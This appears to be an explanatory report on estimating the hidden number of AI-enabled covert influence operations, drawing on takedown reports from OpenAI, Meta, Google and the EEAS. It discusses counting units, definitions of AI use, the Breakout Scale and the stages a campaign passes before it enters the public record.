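# Estimating the Hidden Prevalence of AI-Enabled Influence Operations

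## Influence operations and the problem of the undetected

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway public debate or political decisions while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political parties and activist movements run them, as do marketing firms working for clients they do not name. They usually rely on fake social media accounts, often with websites that pose as local newspapers, and sometimes on invented experts or paid advertisements. Most of what outsiders know about these campaigns comes from the companies and agencies that caught them. Nobody knows how many went undetected, so estimating the total means estimating the size of a deliberately hidden population. Ecologists, epidemiologists and criminologists have long studied related problems, and their methods are the obvious place to start.

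### The definition, and what AI does in an operation

The deception that defines an influence operation concerns identity. An account that poses as a grandmother and shares a true news story on a ministry's orders is part of an influence operation, while a state broadcaster that airs falsehoods under its own name is not. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) uses the term for deceptive attempts to shift opinion or political outcomes "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them".

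Other organisations use similar definitions under other names. Meta uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for networks of accounts that work together under false identities. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), its investigators judge the behaviour, not the content, and treat foreign and domestic networks alike. TikTok's test, as Pegum (2024) explains in *How TikTok counters deceptive behaviour*, is whether accounts coordinate with one another, mislead users or the platform's systems, and try to manipulate public debate. People who campaign together openly do not meet this test.

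The European Union's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), tracks "foreign information manipulation and interference". This category is narrower than "influence operations" because it covers only foreign actors, but wider because the cases in EEAS (2026) involve official state channels as well as covert ones. The vocabulary has been unsettled for years. *Survey on Countering Influence Operations Highlights Steep Challenges, Great Opportunities* (Smith and Thompson, 2020) found thirty-one different terms in use among its respondents, and this variety leads to disputes over what unit to count.

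Generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, can do much of the clerical and creative work in an influence campaign. Operators use it to write and translate posts and comments, and to invent faces and biographies for fake accounts. Some also use it for work the public never sees. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and for help polishing internal work reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operators who had the company's model, Claude, draft campaign plans and operating manuals.

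An AI-enabled operation is an influence operation that uses generative AI for at least one task. This definition is broad enough to include every network in Meta's August 2026 report, some of which used AI only for a synthetic profile photo. AI rarely does all the work. In the Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed the same month, ChatGPT mostly wrote posts promoting a website, while the operators seem to have copied many of the site's articles from real academic work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) points out that one operator may also use several companies' models at different stages. Each company then has only part of the evidence.

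### Who publishes takedown reports

A takedown report is a public account by a platform, AI company or agency of an operation it found and acted against. OpenAI has published them since early 2024, and Anthropic issued three in 2025 before its September 2026 report. A typical OpenAI entry describes the apparent operators, their behavior, what the model produced for them, and the campaign's impact. OpenAI usually grades impact on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far material spread beyond the operation's own accounts.

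AI companies can read the operators' prompts, so they sometimes learn about managers, posting quotas and budgets. They are much less sure what happens to the generated text afterwards. In one case OpenAI matched comments that its model had written to posts on X and Telegram, but could not confirm how the comments got there.

Social platforms can count an operation's accounts and see who followed them, but the operators mostly do their planning elsewhere. For each operation, Meta reports the number of accounts, Pages and groups it removed, the number of followers, any spending on advertisements, the apparent country of origin and the countries targeted. Meta has reported on influence operations since 2017, and its cumulative record includes 53 networks from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China. Its index of past reports shows that they went from quarterly to half-yearly over the last two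 years. TikTok launched a dedicated report in 2024, announcing a count of 15 operations for the first four months of that year (TikTok, 2024).

Google describes its cases more briefly than the other large publishers. Each entry in Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) gives, in a line or two, the number of YouTube channels or web domains the company acted against, the language, the political slant and, in many cases, a country. The entries do not record whether the operators used AI, so they are of little help in counting AI-enabled operations. The bulletin has 34 entries for April 2026 alone, whereas Meta's report for half a year has nine case summaries plus a group of campaigns linked to one persistent Russian operation. This difference does not show that YouTube has a far larger problem than Facebook, because the two companies may divide the same activity into different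 numbers of cases, put different effort into finding it, or publish a different share of what they find.

EEAS analysts monitor open sources and record incidents, but the EEAS does not run a platform and cannot delete content. Several related incidents can make up one campaign. For 2025, the EEAS reported 540 incidents involving about 10,500 channels and left 65% of the incidents unattributed.

Research organisations make up the rest of the field, and their publications vary more. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab passes leads to platforms. NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited centre in Riga, tests how well platforms resist fake engagement and has called the platforms' public reporting inconsistent. The contractor Two Six Technologies trains models to spot malign accounts on X. Its *More Sophistication, Less Slop* usefully describes how those accounts behave but does not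 provide a list of operations.

Few of these publishers claim that their reporting is complete. Anthropic calls its cases the most notable and novel ones and says they "aren't typical misuse". The EEAS describes its data as a selective sample. A published count therefore includes only the operations that someone caught and chose to write about.

### The dark figure

The "dark figure of crime" is criminologists' term for the number of offences that never enter the official statistics, an idea that goes back to the nineteenth-century Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet. Victims may not report an offence because they distrust the police, fear reprisals or do not realise that anyone has committed a crime against them. Epidemiologists have the same problem with undiagnosed cases. A person can carry an infection for years without symptoms, never take a test and so never appear in a register of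 diagnoses. In both fields the official count depends partly on the true number of cases and partly on how hard people look for them.

Influence operations are probably harder to detect than most crimes. Unlike a burglary victim, a reader who has argued online with an invented person usually doesn't know it, and the operator has good reason to keep it that way. According to Pegum, most of the fake behaviour that outsiders can see on TikTok does not come from covert influence networks, which hide their links better and usually take an in-depth technical investigation to uncover.

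The basic relation is short. Let N be the hidden total, the number of operations that exist in a given place and period, detected or not. Let p be the detection probability, the chance that an existing operation ends up on a given list, where a list is the set of cases one source has recorded. Then, on average,

cases on the list = N × p.

Suppose a company publishes 40 cases in a year. If 50 operations existed and the company had an 80% chance of catching each one, the expected count is 50 × 0.8 = 40, and it missed 10. If 400 existed and the chance was 10%, the expected count is also 400 × 0.1 = 40, but it missed 360. The count depends on both the number of operations and the chance of catching each one, so the count alone cannot determine either. Reading the 40 case studies more carefully does not supply the missing information.

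Chance variation does not help much either. If detections are independent, the count would typically differ from 40 by about three cases in the first world and about six in the second. With many years of counts, this difference could in principle distinguish the two worlds, but only if N and p stayed fixed, and there is no reason to think they would.

Trends have the same problem. EEAS found AI in 41 of its incidents in 2024 and in 147 in 2025, a 3.6-fold increase. That factor is the growth in the true number of AI-assisted incidents (N) multiplied by the growth in the share that EEAS finds and recognises as AI-assisted (p). If N had stayed flat, EEAS would have had to become 3.6 times better at finding these incidents or at recognising the AI in them. That seems unlikely for a single year, and Meta also describes AI moving from an occasional tactic to a near-standard one, so most of the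 rise is probably real. Some of it may reflect better detection, but we can't tell how much from the incident counts alone.

The formula also assumes that every case on the list is genuine. If investigators sometimes mistake sincere activists for a covert network, the list includes cases that don't belong in N, and dividing its length by p overestimates N.

### Terms for imperfect detectors and overlapping lists

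When a platform writes software to flag fake accounts, the software's sensitivity is the share of fake accounts it flags, and its specificity is the share of genuine accounts it does not flag. Sensitivity resembles p, the probability that an operation is detected, but it measures performance only on accounts the software has checked. p also depends on whether anybody looked in the right place and whether the company published what it found.

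Prevalence is the share of a defined population, such as posts or accounts, that has a particular feature at a given time. An example is the proportion of all accounts commenting on an election this week that belong to influence operations. N can be a poor guide to prevalence because operations vary so much in size. In May 2026 Google removed 5,090 YouTube channels from a network linked to China, and in another case that month it removed one channel linked to Iran. Each case is a single entry in the bulletin, but the first matters far more to an estimate of the prevalence of fake channels.

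List dependence means that being on one list makes a case more or less likely to be on another. It is easy to find in this field because investigators share leads. OpenAI began one of its February 2026 cases after a lead from Meta, and Google credits leads from Meta and from the Atlantic Council's lab. Sharing leads helps catch operations but makes them harder to count, because the best-known method for estimating a hidden total relies on how much two lists overlap, and shared leads create overlap by themselves.

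### Why the number matters

The simplest reason is money. In the first invented world above, a perfect detection team would find 10 more operations a year, and a funder might reasonably spend the next grant on something else. In the second, it could find 360 more. Real funders don't know which world they are in, so they rely on perceptions. Some of the specialists whom Smith and Thompson surveyed in 2020 feared that large donors would decide the problem was over if Donald Trump lost that year's presidential election. One suspected that donors favoured headline-grabbing claims of successful interference over slow investigations that might find nothing. An academic in the same survey argued that without enough data nobody can determine the extent of the disinformation problem or design a suitable policy response.

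The case for laws and sanctions also depends on how widespread these operations are. The EEAS report opens with the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, describing an exponential rise in the use of AI and calling for sanctions, law enforcement and regulation of the digital space. The authors later note that their data are not exhaustive or representative, and that the real scope could extend far beyond what they recorded. Both statements can be true, but a legislator weighing a costly rule would still want to know roughly how much larger the real scope is.

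Election warnings do not depend heavily on knowing how many operations go undetected. The EEAS names Armenia as a likely target for 2026 because networks and tactics it had seen in Moldova were turning up there, and that inference needs only detected cases. Comparisons between countries are much less reliable. The EEAS recorded 107 incidents aimed at France in 2025 and 11 aimed at Spain. France may well attract more attention from hostile states, but the service does not cover every region or language, and 88% of the content it logged came from X, partly because data from X are easier to get. A government that divided its election-protection budget in proportion to these counts would be assuming that the detection rate, p, is the same everywhere.

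Claims that defences are working also depend on an assumption about p. Meta concludes that behaviour-based detection remains effective against AI-enabled operations, noting that behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis led it to the networks it removed. This is good evidence that the methods catch some AI-enabled operations, but it reveals little about the share they catch, because the report would not include any operation that got past them.

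## What counts as one AI-enabled operation

To estimate how many AI-enabled operations go undetected, an analyst needs one rule for when two pieces of activity belong to the same operation and another for how much AI use makes an operation "AI-enabled". Publishers of takedown reports don't agree on either rule. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI counts 30 covert influence operations that it has exposed in two and a half years. It gives one entry each to cases ranging from a campaign in Africa for which it banned a single ChatGPT account to a Chinese law-enforcement effort that, according to one user's status reports, had hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

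### Actors, operations, accounts, posts and exposures

There are at least five things to count. Actors are the people or organisations in charge, and an operation is a campaign they run. The operation uses accounts to publish posts, and an exposure happens each time somebody sees a post. Platforms usually report exposures as views.

OpenAI's "Fish Food" case shows how far apart these counts can be. The company banned ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The main user once got seven tweets from a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

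So the batch came from one actor and one operation, and it produced six known posts on six accounts and at least 150,000 exposures. The seventh tweet may never have been posted, or the investigators may have missed it. Exposures are the hardest of these counts to estimate from a sample. A researcher who found only one of the six tweets and multiplied its views by six would estimate 342 exposures from the least-viewed tweet and over 900,000 from the most-viewed. Views also overstate the number of people reached, since one person can see several of the posts.

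The choice of unit also changes which operations look large. The table shows five of the nine case summaries in Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026).

| Origin of network | Facebook and Instagram accounts removed | Followers of its Pages | Followers of its Instagram accounts | Spending on ads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Israel, targeting eight countries | 1,259 | 32,500 | 248,000 | $100 |
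| France and Spain, mostly targeting Africa | 14 | 184,200 | 5,400 | $21,400 |
| Russia, targeting Ukraine, Moldova, the Middle East and Africa | 16 | 64,600 | none reported | $27,600 |
| Russia, running a fake think tank | 15 | 200 | 200 | $6,400 |
| Iran, targeting the United States | 35 | none reported | 79,400 | none reported |

The Israeli network had about ninety times as many accounts as the French and Spanish one but spent less than 0.5% as much on ads. Most of its accounts were cheap automated ones that commented on the network's own posts to make them look popular. A platform planning its moderation work might reasonably care most about the number of accounts, while someone worried about voters would care more about the number of exposures.

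Actors and operations don't match up one to one either. The Israeli network was probably a for-hire business with several clients. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed to the actor behind "A2Z", which OpenAI had disrupted the year before, so one actor apparently ran two operations. Conversely, in "Trolling Stone", from OpenAI's February 2026 report, users who were probably in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, among other places, worked on one campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader whom Argentina had arrested. The activity from Pakistan came from a for-hire actor.

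### When one campaign becomes several

Doppelganger, which Meta calls Russia's most persistent covert influence campaign, is a harder case. Meta first reported it in 2022. By late 2024 it was a crude, high-volume operation that ran ads with a little text over an image, without linking to outside websites or trying to build an audience. It mostly targeted Germany, France and Israel. In late January 2026 it stopped for more than a month. It resumed in March with the same tactics and a new target, Hungary, which was about to hold an election. In late May it returned to targeting France and Germany.

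Meanwhile the organisations behind it had started other campaigns. Meta names two of these organisations: the Social Design Agency, a Russian IT and public relations company, and ANO Dialog, a state-linked body that the Moscow city government founded in 2019. Meta describes three of the newer networks in detail. One posed as local news brands for readers in the EU and Ukraine, and another promoted a party in Armenia's June 2026 parliamentary election. The third, aimed at Moldova, the United States and several other countries, ran slanted opinion polls and advertised the results as trustworthy statistics.

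An analyst who counts campaign names gets one operation here. Counting organisations gives two, though they overlap because Doppelganger and a recent Dialog network outsourced work to the same contractor. Counting the original ad campaign and the three newer networks separately gives four, and treating the Hungarian ads as separate gives five. With Meta's nine other cases, the report could contain from 10 to 14 operations.

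Fragmentation makes trends hard to interpret. Meta attributes it to years of defensive pressure. If that's right, effective enforcement can increase the number of operations even while total activity falls. The three newer networks had 135 Facebook and Instagram accounts in total, but Meta gives no comparable figure for the original campaign, so it is hard to say whether Doppelganger as a whole has grown or shrunk.

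It can also be unclear whether to count an operation once or twice when it returns after being exposed. OpenAI (2025) reported on "Stop News" again about a year after first exposing it. The operation had put more effort into short videos, but its mix of propaganda and commercial advertising was consistent with its earlier activity. This looks like one operation that appears twice in the public record.

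A workable rule is to count accounts, websites and personas as one operation when the same people run them together under common brands or a common method. By this rule Doppelganger is four operations, because the Hungarian ads used the old method and each of the three newer networks had its own brands or way of working. Stop News is one operation, and so is the Israeli network, which used the same tactics for all its targets.

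Analysts often don't know who is behind an operation. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) therefore groups observed behaviour into "information manipulation sets" and treats responsibility as a separate judgement. It acknowledges that analysts may still see an operation where there is none, because sincere communities can settle on similar language when they share sources or political views. Analysts may also miss an operation, or presumably mistake one for several, when careful operators spread their work over unrelated infrastructure and use AI to vary their wording. Two publishers who draw these boundaries differently will disagree about which of their cases are the same, which distorts any estimate based on how much their lists overlap.

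### Whether an unused account is a case

Meta also disabled about 575,000 Facebook accounts, most of them dormant, that had been mass-produced in Pakistan. Many had names no Hindi speaker would use, such as strings of one repeated consonant, which suggests an automated script generated them. Meta thinks the accounts were probably stock, left to age so they would look more genuine when used. It filed the case under fraud and called it a "scam supply/enabler operation".

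These dormant accounts should not count as an influence operation. They had not tried to sway anybody, and nothing Meta published suggests that their makers intended them for political use. Their makers may not even have planned to use them, because Meta thinks one group most likely builds such accounts and another deploys them. It is also unclear whether the script involved generative AI. Meta's nine case summaries add up to 1,578 Facebook and Instagram accounts, so including the dormant ones would multiply the total by about 365.

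Excluding dormant accounts has a drawback, because influence operations use the same kind of supply. The network from France and Spain had apparently obtained some of its fake profiles from account farms. OpenAI found a Facebook Page called "Kenya Watchtower" that was originally named "Farmtown5" and probably run by an unrelated supplier. In Hungary, a Russian network activated Pages that it had created months earlier and filled with legitimate news. It seems best to leave dormant accounts out until someone links them to an operation, and then to count them among that operation's accounts. The stock of unused fake accounts is also worth estimating, but as a separate quantity.

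### How much AI use is enough

The case OpenAI named "Dark Clark", one of two in its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), is a good test of the term "AI-enabled". Russian operators worked to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They ran a front organisation called the Social Research Center, apparently through a fake persona named Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the center presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America.

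The center's local employees seem not to have known that they were working for Russians. They produced most of its original content, according to an OpenAI assessment quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online, but such fakes were a minority of the work, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

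Whether Dark Clark is AI-enabled therefore depends on the definition. The next table applies four definitions, from broadest to narrowest, to Dark Clark and three other cases. In "Bogus Bylines", the Iranian operation in the same OpenAI report, operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitches to editors, and got almost 100 articles into roughly a dozen outlets. The Burke Institute is the fake think tank that OpenAI exposed in August 2026, and the Israeli network is the one in Meta's report.

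| AI did this | Dark Clark | Bogus Bylines | Burke Institute | Israeli network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one task of any kind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrote or edited some published material | Yes, a few fakes | Yes | Yes, promotional posts | Yes |
| Produced most of the published material | No | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| Generated content inside an automated posting system | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it | Yes, comments |

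The Burke Institute's entry in the third row rests on a check by OpenAI, which sampled 36 articles from the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. A definition stricter than any in the table would count only operations whose content was all AI-generated. In May 2024 that definition would have produced a count of zero. Michigan Public (2024) quotes Ben Nimmo, then OpenAI's lead investigator, as saying that the operations the company had disrupted mixed human and AI work.

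The broad definition usefully catches operations like Dark Clark, which OpenAI learned about through reports the operators had written with ChatGPT. But it already covers every network in Meta's August 2026 report, so it will soon do little to distinguish AI-enabled operations from others. A rising count under this definition could simply mean that existing propagandists had started using AI for office work.

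Narrower definitions are closer to what most people worry about, which is AI making propaganda cheaper or more convincing. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, contrasted two operations in comments to NPR. He thought the Russians had used AI as a shortcut and that it had helped get them caught. For the Iranians, he said, AI produced language that read as authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which would have been much harder for a similar operation a few years ago. The broad definition doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

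Narrow definitions are harder to apply, however, because each company sees only part of an operation's AI use. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. Later that month the same user asked it to polish a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead. The related memes and posts that OpenAI found online did not appear to come from its models, but the user's reports mentioned locally run Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Labels on the site that hosted the memes indicated that at least some were AI-generated.

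Operators also hide their use of AI. The user behind OpenAI's "No Bell" case, the single-account campaign in Africa, sometimes asked for text without em-dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. In one article on a Ghanaian news site, someone removed the dashes and left a sentence garbled. An analyst with only the published text will often have to record AI use as "unknown", and counting every unknown as "no" would understate how common AI use is.

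### Grading impact with the Breakout Scale

Counting operations treats a failed campaign and a successful one alike, so it is tempting to turn to existing measures of impact. OpenAI's usual measure is the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, in 2020. It has six categories:

1. The content stays in one community on one platform.
2. It spreads to other communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading further.
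3. It spreads among several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media pick it up.
5. Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call to violence.

The scale follows where content travels, so its grades can differ a lot from audience size. OpenAI put Fish Food at the top of Category 3, despite the tweet with over 150,000 views, because it saw no mainstream outlet repeat the content. It put No Bell at the low end of Category 4. One of No Bell's Facebook Pages had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none, but African news sites had published its articles. Bogus Bylines got Category 4 for its articles and Category 2 for its social media comments.

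Dark Clark is the first operation OpenAI has placed in Category 5. The operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. According to NPR, a Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place, and a Polish report about it prompted a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest barring entry to people who professed support for Bandera. These reports are good evidence that the impersonation had an effect, although OpenAI warns that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

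Critics of the scale argue that it fits only operations that want a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, proposes a replacement that also considers conversations between individuals and AI systems, how far fake personas have become part of a community, and information contained in AI models. The paper builds on Anthropic's view that some operations need measures of relationship building as well as viral reach, which the company expressed in April 2025 after catching a business that ran fake personas for paying clients.

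That criticism seems fair. A persona that spends a year befriending forty members of a local activist group might never get past Category 1 but could still matter more than a tweet with 150,000 views.

Neither framework measures prevalence, though. Each grades operations that have already been discovered, so a list of grades doesn't show how many remain undiscovered. The Breakout Scale's categories are also ranks, so it makes no sense to add them up and treat two Category 2 operations as equal to one in Category 4. Grades are still worth recording for each case, because an operation that reaches the news is probably easier to discover than one that stays in a small group.

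### A definition of the target population

An estimate of prevalence must define its population by unit, place, period and a criterion for AI use. The unit is the operation, defined as activity with shared operators and shared brands or methods. It is better to define place by target audience than by country of origin, because content usually reveals its target, while origin can mislead. Meta traced one network to France and Spain but thinks its freelancers were working for Russians.

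A calendar year is a sensible counting period. With monthly counts, Doppelganger would drop out of February 2026 and reappear in March as if it were new. An operation should count in any year in which it published something or tried to. This rule leaves out plans that were never carried out, such as the Rybar proposals for interference in Africa. Those had annual budgets of up to $600,000, but OpenAI could find no matching activity on the ground.

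For AI, the broad criterion of at least one task is the practical starting point, because takedown reports usually contain enough evidence to apply it. A second, smaller count should cover operations that published AI-made or AI-edited material. The full definition then runs as follows:

The count includes all influence operations that, in a given calendar year, published or tried to publish material for an audience in a given country and used generative AI for at least one task.

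This population excludes the dormant Pakistani accounts. Bogus Bylines counts in both 2025 and 2026 if its operators were already using AI in 2025, because its known articles run from July 2025 to October 2026. Dark Clark counts once in each of the totals for Peru, Argentina and Bolivia but only once in a total for Latin America, so adding up the country totals would count it three times.

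## How cases reach the public record

A covert campaign enters the public record only if it leaves a trace that some observer can see. Someone must then investigate the trace, link it to the other parts of the campaign, conclude that the whole is covert and coordinated, and publish the findings. Campaigns that drop out at any of these steps probably differ from those that are published, so a takedown list is probably a skewed sample as well as an incomplete one.

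The detection probability, p, is the product of the chances of passing each filter:

p = P(visible) × P(investigated) × P(linked) × P(judged covert and coordinated) × P(published)

Each term applies only to cases that have passed the earlier filters. If, for illustration, a case had an 80% chance of passing each of the five filters, p would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the record would miss about two-thirds of operations. At 60% per filter, p would be about 8%. Nobody knows the real values, but individual cases show how the losses happen.

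### The "cyber special operations" case

The most revealing one is the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, which OpenAI described in February 2026. The ChatGPT user behind the plan, who was linked to Chinese law enforcement, called such work "cyber special operations". The draft that ChatGPT refused to help with, which dated from mid-October 2025 and followed Takaichi's public criticism of the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, had six parts:

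- posting and amplifying negative comments about Takaichi
- attacking Takaichi's stance on immigrants, including through complaints to Japanese politicians from email accounts posing as foreign residents
- stirring up anger over the cost of living
- accusing Takaichi of far-right leanings
- stirring up anger over US tariffs, to distract from relations with China
- spreading positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia

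At the end of the month, the user returned with a status report that closely followed the draft but left out the part about Inner Mongolia. According to the user, operators had asked Japanese influencers for support and launched a set of hashtags, including one that translates as "right-wing symbiont". The user also said that platforms had taken down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in its first few days.

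Other status reports from the same user described a much larger effort. In one, the user claimed that 300 operators in a single province were working on influence operations, and in others mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. OpenAI infers from these reports that the operation had at least hundreds of staff. The user also wrote of thousands of accounts, over 300 foreign platforms and more than 100 tactics, and said that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese models that anyone can download and run on their own computers. In one update, the user reported over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts drew more than 300 shares or comments.

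All of this was one person's account of the work, so OpenAI's investigators searched the open internet for matching activity.

| What the user claimed | What OpenAI found |
| --- | --- |
| Operators launched hashtags against Takaichi | One hashtag appeared in small numbers on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October 2025, with memes on the planned themes |
| Platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts | No public evidence either way |
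| A website published personal details of over 20 dissidents | A site with the same name in its logo, which OpenAI had linked to the Chinese operation "Spamouflage" in 2024 |
| Operators spread fake obituaries of the dissident Jie Lijian | Voice of America had reported such posts in 2023, and an X account posing as Jie's funeral committee dated from that summer |
| Thousands of false complaints led X to restrict Hui Bo, another critic | X had restricted the account, but nothing showed whether anyone had sent the complaints |
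| Operators opened Bluesky accounts in dissidents' names | Five accounts posing as Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024 |
| Teams in the province tested Chinese AI models | No confirmation |
| Operators posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident | No confirmation, since open-source research rarely reaches offline activity |

The hashtag is the strongest match because it was rare and the user had named it. It also led to more evidence. A YouTube channel created on 27 October used both the original hashtag and a more idiomatic later version, which suggests that the same people had corrected their Japanese. One X account that attacked Takaichi in November had spent five days in January insulting the dissident known as Teacher Li and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders, so the Japanese campaign probably shared operators with older ones.

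The staffing figures are weaker evidence, because an official writing for superiors has reason to exaggerate the size of the effort. The failures are more believable, since such an official would be unlikely to invent the loss of 200 accounts. The choice of AI model is also uncertain. According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), the campaign likely used locally hosted Chinese models. OpenAI's written account is more cautious. OpenAI concludes that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT, but could not confirm the claim that the province experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen.

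The campaign posts that OpenAI could see had almost no audience. No video on the YouTube channel had more than four views a month after the channel opened, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108. But outsiders could judge the campaign only by the posts that had survived, and platforms may have removed almost 200 accounts.

### Leaving a trace that someone can see

The Takaichi campaign became public because one official used ChatGPT to edit reports. If the official had used a local copy of Qwen instead, OpenAI would have had no prompts to examine, no hashtag to search for and no reason to look at a few unpopular memes on Pixiv.

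In the "No Bell" case, the user asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini, and later to modify a picture that seemed to have come from Gemini. OpenAI could read those requests, but only Google could have read any prompts entered into Gemini. When operators run a model on their own machines, nobody else can read the prompts.

This blind spot is probably larger for some countries than for others. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026), a paper for the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats, concludes that China-linked operators can already rely on domestic AI tools, while Russia-linked ones use whatever is on the open market. If so, American AI companies' lists of operations should capture a smaller share of Chinese operations than of Russian ones. It is hard to say how much smaller, because Chinese operators keep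 appearing in them. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI exposed the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign, which produced comments and images blaming AI data centres for rising electricity bills. Investigators linked it to a private Chinese technology company.

Social platforms can see activity that outsiders cannot. The "cyber special operations" user described a harassment campaign against a pro-Taiwan account on X, in which more than 50 fake accounts posted hostile comments. Anyone could have read the comments, but only X could check the operators' claims that they had also sent the target terrorist images by direct message and filed false reports. Meta says that its systems typically block Doppelganger's ads before anyone sees them, so an outside researcher might find little sign of that part of the campaign on Facebook.

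Outsiders can monitor only what platforms let them collect. The EEAS reports that most major platforms restrict the data it would need to gauge the scale of manipulation, which is partly why X dominates its records. Its analysts often find incidents aimed at Ukraine and eastern Europe on Telegram, and incidents aimed at particular African countries in Facebook groups and Pages. An operation that runs mainly in Facebook groups is therefore less likely to enter the EEAS's records than an identical one on X.

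### Getting someone to investigate

An influence operation can leave visible traces and still go unrecorded if nobody is looking for them. Nearly half of the incidents that the EEAS recorded in 2025 followed specific events, such as elections or breaking news. Operators do exploit such moments, but analysts also watch more closely during elections than at other times. A slow campaign about a mine or a port, in a language that nobody on the team reads, is much less likely to be noticed.

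Investigations also tend to grow out of earlier ones. OpenAI began investigating No Bell after a lead from Meta, and Meta came across the large Israeli network while already looking into suspicious activity in the region. This is sensible, since one network often leads to another, but it makes operators with no ties to a known network harder to find, and those cases matter most for estimating the hidden total.

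Even a specific tip may go nowhere. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* describes what happened to tips in the 2020 US election. DiResta worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied influence operations and started a partnership to monitor that election. The US State Department's Global Engagement Center, which was set up to counter foreign propaganda, sent the partnership 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. The researchers checked them and thought nine were worth passing to a platform. Platforms ignored some of what the partnership sent them. Figures for this stage are rare, but 15 tips is a tiny sample, and DiResta is defending the project against accusations of censorship. Some of the six rejected tips presumably deserved rejection, so a dropped tip does not always mean a missed operation.

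Platforms also devote different resources to detection, and their datasets include only the operators they caught, which may bias the data towards less sophisticated tactics. For these reasons, *Paths to Influence* (Linvill and Warren, 2023), an economic model of how operators choose their tactics, considers platform data a poor basis for estimating what operators do. DiResta's account provides some direct evidence of unequal effort, as the Stanford team found that accounts Meta had already identified, 81 of them linked to China, were still active on X.

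### Linking the parts

If the almost 200 removals in the Takaichi campaign did happen, they may still not have added to any count of influence operations. A platform can remove a fake account because it was registered in bulk or its posting looks automated, without anyone noticing that it is part of a network or that its target is a Japanese politician. The removals would then appear, if anywhere, in a total for spam or fake accounts, even though they may have done more to stop the campaign than any report did.

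The remaining parts were spread over at least four services. A hashtag from the user's own status report, which no platform would have had, linked them. Operations that avoid such a distinctive marker, or use a different one on every service, should be harder to piece together.

AI can make an operation's posts easier or harder to connect. The EEAS observes that AI-written posts often follow near-identical templates across languages, which makes them easy for analysts to connect. But operators can also use the same tools to vary their posts.

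X's announcement of August 2026 is a good example of an incomplete disclosure. Nitzberg (2026), in *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, reported that X had found a bot farm of 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, including 200 (0.1%) whose posts could manipulate debate about American AI and energy policy. DiResta points out that X did not explain what the other 199,800 were doing, or whether the 200 were a separate campaign or one theme in a huge spam operation. DiResta also thinks that OpenAI's data centre case from June involved part of the same network. X's announcement could therefore describe one new operation, several, or one that was already on the public record.

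### Judging that it is covert and coordinated

Once investigators have a set of linked accounts, they still have to classify it. Facebook acts against plenty of deception that falls below its threshold for coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Gleicher (2020), then the company's head of security policy, described such enforcement as routine in *Inauthentic Behavior Report* and acknowledged grey areas between acceptable and deceptive behaviour. A network that falls just short of the threshold can lose its accounts without being counted as an influence operation in Meta's cumulative record.

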